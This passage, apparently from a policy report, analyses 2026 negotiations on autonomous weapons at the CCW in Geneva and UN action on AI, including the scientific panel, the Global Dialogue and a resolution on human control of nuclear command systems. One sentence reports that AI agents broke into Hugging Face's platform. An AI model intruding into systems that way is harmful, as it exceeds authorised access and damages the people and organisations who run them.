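A president could in principle declare a consensus over one objection, as the chair of the Cancún climate conference did with Bolivia. The 2006 draft lets the president rule on points of order, and a ruling stands unless the conference overturns it. But Bolivia mattered little to the success of a climate agreement, whereas a weapons agreement adopted over the objection of Russia or the United States would lack the support of a state whose weapons it was meant to cover.

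### Twelve years without a mandate

Autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, an independent expert on unlawful killings, submitted a report on them to the Human Rights Council. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalled this in an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The CCW parties also took up the subject in 2013, began informal expert meetings in 2014, and set up the formal expert group in 2016.

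In 2018, a handful of states, including the United States and Russia, blocked a move to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign against these weapons, also named South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Den.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended the same way. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* blamed Russia and the United States, and sources at the talks told Reuters that India also doubted the need for a treaty. The parties settled for two more week-long expert sessions (United Nations, 2022).

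Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made the procedure itself an obstacle. At the first of those sessions, in March 2022, Russia held up the agenda, and delegations had to talk informally. In later years it complained mainly about observers, such as the EU and campaign groups, who may attend but do not decide. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reported that a Russian objection to them forced the whole annual meeting of November 2023 into informal session. At the 2024 meeting, Russia spoke six times and 15 other states replied or joined in before that meeting also went informal, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

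By then, few governments wanted to preside over the 2026 review conference. According to Reaching Critical Will, the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, could not find a candidate either. The job went to Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador.

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), and the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. But reaching consensus meant weakening the text. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

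### The proposals for the Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), only about a dozen states supported that deadline, but a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold has given the most detailed public account of the closed sessions. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

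The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Euronews described France as one of several states that took a middle position and proposed combining binding and non-binding rules. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already regulates these weapons, according to the news site The Insider. Israel also opposed the majority's plan, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters, though accounts of the week contain little about what its delegates did.

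Opponents of new law point out that the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a commander who launches a drone that cannot tell a bus from a tank may be breaking it. Supporters answer that the existing rules assume a human makes the judgement. If the drone chooses the target an hour after launch, it is hard to identify who should have taken precautions at the moment of attack, or whom to prosecute afterwards.

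### Russia's objections to observers

Russia began the conference by objecting to observers taking part in the debate, which blocked the agenda and stopped proceedings before noon on the first day. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Thöni was still trying to resolve the impasse six hours later. The parties continued their talks behind closed doors for much of the week.

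Russia had already raised this dispute at the preparatory meeting in September. It argued that chapter 10 of the rules gives non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also complained that observers had made "politicized" accusations against it in 2022 and 2023. It accepted the rules for that one meeting, on condition that observers kept to their specialities and made no accusations against states.

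The 2006 draft supports part of this argument. Campaign groups may attend public meetings, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Organisations with observer status at the UN, including the EU, "may participate as observer in the deliberations". Russia's argument was therefore reasonable for campaign groups but weak for the EU, which had supported Ukraine since the invasion. Campaigners suspected that Russia mainly wanted to avoid public criticism of its own weapons.

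The objection had effects beyond the delay. Closed sessions kept out the organisations that usually report who has objected to what. They also kept out states that are not parties, and the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president about this exclusion on the last day, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The parties never formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols, which is the purpose of a review conference.

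### The night of 20 November

By Thursday evening, all the important words in the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which UN negotiators use to mark disputed text. Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to the main question. The conference was due to finish on Friday evening but ran over.

Delegates carried on in a smaller room upstairs. During a break before midnight, they spent a long time huddled around Russia's representative, and later a group of 15 held hushed talks on a staircase, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Such a group can speed up drafting, as similar groups do in trade talks, but under consensus it can't settle anything that a state outside it is prepared to reject.

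Løvold's account shows how the wording changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
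| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text. Its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected a bargaining tactic, since his inability to compromise shifted the pressure to do so onto them. The parties adopted the final wording between four and five in the morning.

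### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

A mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument settles in advance that delegations will bargain over a final text and that this text will bind the states that ratify it. The delegations can still fail to agree.

The new mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" leaves the text's contents and legal status open. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and on "other possible measures". In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a protocol, according to Anews.

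The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the absence of the word "binding". In 2019, the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted a binding treaty. The verb was enough there because the mandate named a convention as the product. If the Geneva text had told the experts to elaborate a protocol, the majority would have had most of what it wanted.

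Suppose Austria proposes the sentence "Parties shall not use autonomous weapons that target people" in 2027. If the group were writing a protocol, an opponent would have to argue against the ban itself. Under the new mandate, an opponent can reply that "should not" would do as well, because nobody has decided whether the text will be legally binding. The same delegation can also block the group's recommendation in 2028, or block action on it when the parties meet.

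The new mandate still goes slightly further than the one from 2023, because it calls for an instrument rather than elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding text was "still open". But Reaching Critical Will wrote in 2023 that the wording of that year's mandate was designed to give an illusion of moving towards negotiations, and the criticism applies almost as well to the new one. The Greek news site Infocom reported that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

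### Who objected, and who let others object

Before the night session began, one diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Both could be right, since one objection can block a decision under consensus, and other countries that share it do not need to object themselves.

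The American position is the hardest to classify. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible, but diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said Russia was filibustering while the United States was looking for a text everyone could accept. The majority gave up the word "protocol" on Friday night to win both countries' agreement. By 2:00, Russia was the only state reported to be holding out. The United States therefore shares responsibility for the loss of the binding form, but Russia alone appears responsible for the loss of "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". That reading depends on accounts from people who wanted a stronger text, and American delegates may have objected in private.

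According to the Guardian's report, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany also resisted a new binding law, preferring a non-binding agreement. The same report listed European and NATO states among those that supported a protocol or were willing to have one. Both statements can be true if some of these governments preferred a non-binding text but would not have blocked a binding one. Russia kept the question from reaching that stage, so they did not have to choose.

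China risked even less. It abstained on the October resolution calling for negotiations, then told the conference it was willing to consider a protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China can speak favorably of a treaty while others prevent one, and it keeps developing autonomous weapons.

None of this proves that these governments were relying on Russia to object for them. A government that is content with a weak result behaves the same way as one that has arranged for someone else to take the blame. Russia withdrawing its objection would test this, because some of the six might then have to object themselves and face criticism from their own parliaments and campaign groups.

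### What the objections achieved

Russia could have kept its own army free of new rules without blocking the mandate, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. But a protocol would have created a written standard. Other governments, courts and journalists could have measured Russian or American weapons against it, and arms buyers might have asked for products that complied. The blocking states postponed that standard until 2028 at the earliest and kept their veto over whatever comes next.

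The United States and Russia did not get everything they wanted. The United States had asked for five years and a text that would be non-binding from the start, but accepted two years with the legal form undecided. Russia had rejected any negotiations, but agreed to a process that is supposed to end in a written instrument.

Russia could have prevented even that, because the expert group's mandate ended in 2026 and a single objection to the final text would have left the CCW with no process on autonomous weapons. The most likely reason it didn't object is that a complete failure would have given about 100 governments a good argument for moving the subject to the General Assembly, where Russia has one vote in 193. Russia can veto the results in Geneva, so even a weak process there is useful to it. It may instead have wanted to avoid standing alone in public, or been indifferent to a mandate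 that commits nobody.

The majority made its concessions for a similar reason. Meyer said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". Governments that want rules on the use of these weapons in Ukraine or the Middle East need the armies fighting there to accept them. To keep those armies in the negotiations, they gave up almost every important word of their proposal.

### The votes in New York

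The same states vote very differently when a majority is enough. The General Assembly's First Committee, which includes every UN member, handles disarmament and votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
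| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In 2025, 156 states backed the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots. Support has stayed near 160 for several years, but the opposition has changed. India no longer votes against, while the United States and Israel now do. Human Rights Watch (2025) listed all three, along with Russia, as the most notable blockers in Geneva.

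By 2026 the Trump administration, which objects to international rules on AI in general, had taken office. The 2026 resolution also called for negotiations, whereas the 2024 text had led only to a round of consultations in New York. Either change could explain the American vote, though the US refusal to sign the Paris summit statement suggests that the change of government mattered a good deal.

Even so, the 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. At the November conference, more than 95 spoke for one. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 that were ready in September to start negotiating, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The numbers shrink partly because the CCW has fewer members than the UN, and partly because each step commits a government to more. A vote for a resolution commits it to almost nothing, while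 a negotiation may end in a treaty that its defence ministry has to obey. None of the six states that preferred a non-binding text in Geneva had voted against the October resolution.

### Ways around the objectors

The 70 parties in the last count exceed the 65 that Article 8 requires, so those that want a treaty could ask the Secretary-General to call a negotiating conference over Russia's objection. In August, Stop Killer Robots had mentioned this as an option if the review conference could not agree on a mandate, though it cared more about starting negotiations than about the route. Each government would have to answer a letter individually, which would test how many meant what they said. Some would hesitate if Washington objected. The conference would also probably have to adopt its protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could attend and block the result.

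States can avoid a consensus rule by moving to another forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. They had a finished text and an American vote in favour, both of which supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons lack.

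A conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024 drew more than 900 representatives from 140 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. Ministers there wanted a treaty but admitted that it was hard to take concrete action without the most powerful states. The UN General Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in May 2025, with officials from 96 countries.

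### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Twice before, governments have gone outside the CCW and written a treaty without the main military powers. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. Canada then invited all willing states to return in a year to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part but refused to sign when it failed to get an exception for its mines in Korea. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the text.

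The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention kept this approach for their own meetings. Draft rules from 2004 require them to seek general agreement first, then allow a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same path. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference could not agree to negotiate on them. Norway started a separate process in February 2007 with states that had already accepted the aim of a ban, and 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The rules of the Dublin conference, published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions, let the president put questions to a vote. The talks took about 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty, told the Guardian in November that 15 months is enough to negotiate a treaty.

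The United States tried afterwards to get a weaker protocol on cluster munitions through the CCW. In 2011 about 50 states, most of them parties to the new ban, used the consensus rule to block it because they thought it would legitimise weapons they had just outlawed.

Both treaties had large effects even though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed out of them. Parties destroyed more than 55 million landmines and all the cluster munitions they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell by more than half in the first 15 years of the landmine ban. Some states outside the treaties also changed their behaviour. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, but it had stopped exporting them before the landmine treaty existed, so the treaty can't be the only reason for its restraint.

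These effects faded when the weapons became useful again. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. The bans, which lacked the main military powers, worked best while their members did not expect to fight one of those powers.

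### Would the same approach work for autonomous weapons?

A treaty without the great powers would still have value, which makes the supporters' case stronger than the usual objection allows. Many of its members would have police forces, armies and arms industries of their own, and they could agree not to build or buy weapons that hunt people, or to export the components. The experts' report would give them a draft to start from, which the founders of the landmine treaty had to write for themselves.

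But by 1997 the main military powers had used mines for decades and could do without many of them. Autonomous weapons are new, and armies expect to need them more each year. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much more useful. Governments that accepted a ban would give up a growing advantage.

Checking compliance would also be harder than it is for landmines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers blow them up, but whether a drone is autonomous depends on its software. An update could let the same aircraft attack without the pilot's approval it previously needed for each strike. The campaign against landmines relied heavily on evidence that anyone could see, and injuries from mines usually show what caused them. Injuries from a drone strike don't show whether the drone was autonomous,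 and Anews noted that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack.

The most serious difference is who would join. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both earlier treaties, which had more influence because they included well-armed members. In November, all four were among the states that preferred a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. If they stayed out, most members of the new treaty would be countries that do not build such weapons, though a few, such as Brazil, do. The treaty could still set a standard for the rest of the world, as the landmine treaty did, but it would start with much less influence over major armies.

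A narrower treaty might attract more governments. The Red Cross wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on drones that target individual soldiers would not cover air defences or most anti-tank weapons, so European governments could accept it while giving up less military capability. Finland or Poland might still refuse, since they expect to face more soldiers than they can field.

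Governments that want a treaty must now choose when to leave the Geneva talks. If they start separate negotiations in 2027, France or Germany can argue that the expert group deserves its two years. Another failure in Geneva would make that argument much less convincing in 2028, but by then the weapons will be in wider use and harder to give up.

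## The United Nations: majority votes and the Security Council veto

Russia could weaken the mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva because no decision there could pass if it objected. In the UN General Assembly, a country that objects can only ask for a vote, and each of the 193 members has one vote. In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the membership of a new scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2. It has far more power in the Security Council, where it holds a formal veto. The Assembly has adopted several texts on AI that leading powers opposed. The Council has held several meetings on AI but has not adopted a resolution on it.

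### What each body can decide

Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but some decisions take effect at once because they concern the UN itself. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and each member's share of it, creates committees and appoints people to them. It can appoint a panel by vote, but a resolution that nuclear-armed states must keep humans in control of their weapons changes nothing unless those states act.

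Security Council decisions bind every UN member, including those without a seat, but they need nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member voting against. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. In January 2022 Russia forced a vote on whether the Council should discuss its troops near Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting against, and the meeting went ahead. A permanent member therefore can't keep AI off the Council's agenda if nine members want to discuss it, but it can block a resolution.

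### How the Panel and the Dialogue began

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023. It reported in 2024 that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent non-UN initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. Its recommendations included a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year, but it did not yet recommend an international AI agency. That September, member states included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) recounts.

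Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work. As co-facilitators, their ambassadors had roughly the same control over the draft as an AI summit host has over a summit text.

The negotiations were informal, so it is hard to establish which government asked for which concession. The result is weaker than what the advisory body wanted, however, and most of its limits suit the large powers:

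- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days once a year, and its co-chairs write a summary instead of negotiating a text.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess existing research. It cannot demand unpublished information from companies or governments, and its reports should inform policy without prescribing it.
- Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

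Developing countries seem to have compromised too. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". He warned the others not to mistake this for giving up its main demand, which was help for poorer countries to build their own skills, equipment and institutions, known in UN documents as capacity-building.

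The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. That morning, the United States asked for a vote on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So the US was willing to oppose a minor resolution alone but let the AI resolution pass. Perhaps negotiators had already removed whatever the US would have opposed, or perhaps the Trump administration had not yet decided how strongly to oppose the UN on AI.

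When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York that September, most governments called for cooperation and only the United States pushed back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In the Security Council the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

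### The vote on the Panel's members

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats on the Panel. Guterres recommended a list of members, and the Assembly considered it on 12 February 2026. The Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but the American representative asked for a recorded one. She expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel as it stood and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

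Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Panel. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian expert, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

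The panel can only write reports, so the objection that it would "regulate" AI does not fit its mandate very well. The American concern makes more sense if it is about what the reports might lead to. A UN report describing a risk gives other governments a reason to ask for rules, much as reports from the UN's climate panel did for emissions.

Some supporters also had worries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The British representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that there had been a vote at all. The same document shows that the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's inspection unit that day without a vote, so Washington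 was opposing the UN's work on AI while keeping its place elsewhere in the organisation.

The American vote did not delay the Panel, whose members began their three-year term the same day. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, became its co-chairs.

### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries, nearly six times the number of countries at Bletchley Park. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. The EU's diplomatic service gave higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants (EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026)).

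The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release. Governments that lack the data centres to build frontier models have more immediate problems than losing control of one, and they are the majority in a body where each state has one vote.

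The Panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Guterres asked for common ways to test the most advanced systems, a pledge by companies to protect children, and a global fund to give poorer countries access to skills, data and computing power. The Estonian co-chair was more modest, saying in the opening session that the aim was to understand differences better and find areas of agreement, not to eliminate differences (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*).

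The Dialogue's formal product was the co-chairs' summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw governments and others converging:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit from AI or govern it.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout a system's life.
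- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Few people could object to these points, and none of them includes a request to a particular government. Six months earlier, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six concrete results, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a mechanism to make national regulations compatible. The first Dialogue produced none of them. But the New York University centre had expected the work to span the first two meetings, so the second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is a fairer test.

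According to the *Christian Science Monitor*, as relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha, the United States sent one official of assistant-secretary rank from the Commerce Department, and the UN's list of featured speakers included no senior American. Guancha had an obvious interest in the contrast with China's large delegation. A White House official did speak at another meeting in Geneva the next day.

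China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and offered China's help with capacity-building. He also defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without taking sides (Xinhua, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, 2026). That definition suits China, whose companies sell AI to governments that the United States is pressing not to buy it.

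China was more visible, but not clearly more committed. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, thought both powers were only "technically in the room" and reluctant to accept collective commitments. China's statement contained offers and principles but nothing that would limit Chinese laboratories. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said that week that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

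### The vote on nuclear command systems

The Assembly had already acted without the large powers on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These systems detect attacks, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons, led the proposal. Nuclear powers had once tested their weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

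The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies committing to this, and it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The table is based on RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, which also reports the reasons most of these states gave.

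| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text missed other nuclear risks from AI and differences between national systems |
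| India | Abstained | None reported |

The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China had done so in Lima a year before, but the resolution covers more than the decision to launch. Suppose a country uses AI to search satellite images for missile launches, and the software alerts an officer, who calls the president. A human still decides whether to fire, which satisfies the Lima statement. It is harder to say whether a human has "control and oversight" of the warning system, particularly if the officer has three minutes and no way of checking the alert. The nuclear powers may have voted as they did to keep that question open.

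As with autonomous weapons, they also had reason to avoid a written standard, and the demand to publish national policies would have opened a secretive subject to yearly questions. RSIS considers the resolution a real step for that reason. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful and stresses the gap between states with nuclear weapons and those without. That gap seems more important for now, because only nine governments can carry out the main demand and none of them voted for the resolution.

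On the same day the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for informal talks in Geneva on military AI more generally. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea had opposed a similar text in committee (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The American delegation argued that the resolution could lead towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Since the resolution only arranged talks, the change in the American position probably had more to do with the new administration than with the text.

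### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly, and the member that holds it can choose a subject to promote. Britain used its turn in July 2023 to hold the Council's first meeting on the risks of AI. China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss the subject at all. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a second meeting in December 2024. The Trump administration was in office by the next one, in September 2025, where Kratsios gave the speech that rejected global governance.

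On 23 September 2026, the Council, chaired by the French foreign minister, heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's platform two months earlier. Bengio spoke for the Panel and called the dangers "real and imminent". Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that international cooperation was necessary. Amodei warned of "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

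Amodei made the most specific requests. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate systems and verify what others are doing, and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents.

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that governments responded with familiar positions. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Britain said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and France called for an international framework. Britain and France supported rules for companies, but they had opposed rules for their own arsenals ten months earlier,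 when they voted against the Assembly's text on nuclear command systems.

Two days after the briefing, the White House announced the incident channel with China. The channel was one of the things Amodei had asked for, but it linked two governments rather than all 193 UN member states.

### Why the Council has adopted nothing binding

The Council could act on AI if it decided that a use of it threatened international peace. No permanent member has had to veto such a resolution, because governments rarely spend months on a draft they expect one of the five to veto. The Council can also issue presidential statements, which carry less weight, but all fifteen members have to agree to them.

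American opposition alone would be enough to stop a binding rule on frontier AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that neither leading power could accept one at present. The United States hosts the main companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from an international agreement that restrains them. China could not accept inspections that showed outsiders the internals of its models and how its companies train them. Fu Cong could still ask for stronger regulation at little risk to China, because the Americans refuse first and China has not had to say what kind of inspection it would allow.

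Private consultations also filter what reaches the Council. One member, known as the penholder and usually the United States, Britain or France, leads the drafting on a given subject. On difficult subjects, the penholder tends to consult the other permanent members before the ten elected ones. The elected members may never see a draft if the five permanent members disagree, and they have little time and limited room to change one that the five have agreed on.

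The best precedent for AI is resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Security Council's five permanent members worked on the text privately for months before formally giving it to the ten elected members in March. Pakistan, an elected member with its own nuclear arsenal, had strong reservations and obtained some changes. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously five weeks after the elected members received the text, and it bound nearly 180 countries that had no vote.

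A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could take the same route. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a text and the other three permanent members voted for it, they would need only four elected members to make it binding on all states. Seven of the ten elected members could block it by withholding their votes, but that would require unusual unity. The Council may therefore be the quickest place to make a rule that the leading powers want, though it is the slowest for a rule that one of them dislikes.

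There is no good public evidence of the five permanent members negotiating such a text on AI. The clearest sign of their preferences is that Russia opposed the nuclear resolution on the grounds that the nuclear-armed states should talk first. The United States and China were also discussing their incident channel before the Council met in September.

Wilkinson and colleagues think that a serious AI crisis could change these calculations, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a small test of this idea, made the subject urgent enough to bring three chief executives and founders to the Council, but the only new arrangement that followed between the leading powers was bilateral. A crisis that killed people might have a larger effect. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance so that governments don't have to start from nothing.

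### What it costs to be outvoted

The UN needs several things from the United States that a majority vote cannot supply, including money. The Assembly assigns the United States 22% of the UN's regular budget but cannot make the country pay on time, and it has fallen well behind. A member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, but this is a weak threat to a government that is usually in the minority there. Guterres's proposed AI fund would depend even more on goodwill, because rich countries could decline to contribute.

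Data is harder to replace. The Panel can read everything that researchers, including Americans, publish, so the US government's opposition has little effect on its access to published work. But companies keep many test results, incident details and information about unreleased models to themselves or share them only with their own governments. A UN report on whether current models could help someone make a pathogen will therefore be weaker than one that American evaluators could write.

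Experts are the easiest participants for the UN to keep, because the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and a government's vote against the Panel does not remove scientists who live in that country. American companies have also stayed closer to the UN than the US government has. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sit on a commission on AI that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched in Geneva that July.

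The votes change little in practice unless states comply with them. The nuclear-armed states can keep building their command systems as before. Countries that outvote the United States in the Assembly still depend on its technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes their choice as one between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download.

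The loss to the United States is harder to measure. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece in Chinese state media, cited the Panel vote as proof that Washington wants a small club it controls. Linda Bonyo, a less partisan observer who founded a Kenyan legal organisation, told the *Monitor* that her group used to hold international online meetings in the East African afternoon so that Americans could join. It now holds them in the morning, which is easier for Chinese participants.

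A government that stays out also has less say over the details. The International Telecommunication Union announced a working group in Geneva to write standards for AI agents. The United States had approved the group's creation but had not joined it. If those standards later appear in other countries' purchasing rules, American companies will have to meet requirements that their government did not help write, although the companies may join the group themselves.

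China has avoided most of these drawbacks by voting for texts that place few demands on it and abstaining on more demanding ones, such as the nuclear resolution. Its priorities also win support in the Assembly, though not necessarily because of its own efforts. Developing countries wanted capacity-building at the top of the agenda long before China's ambassador mentioned it.

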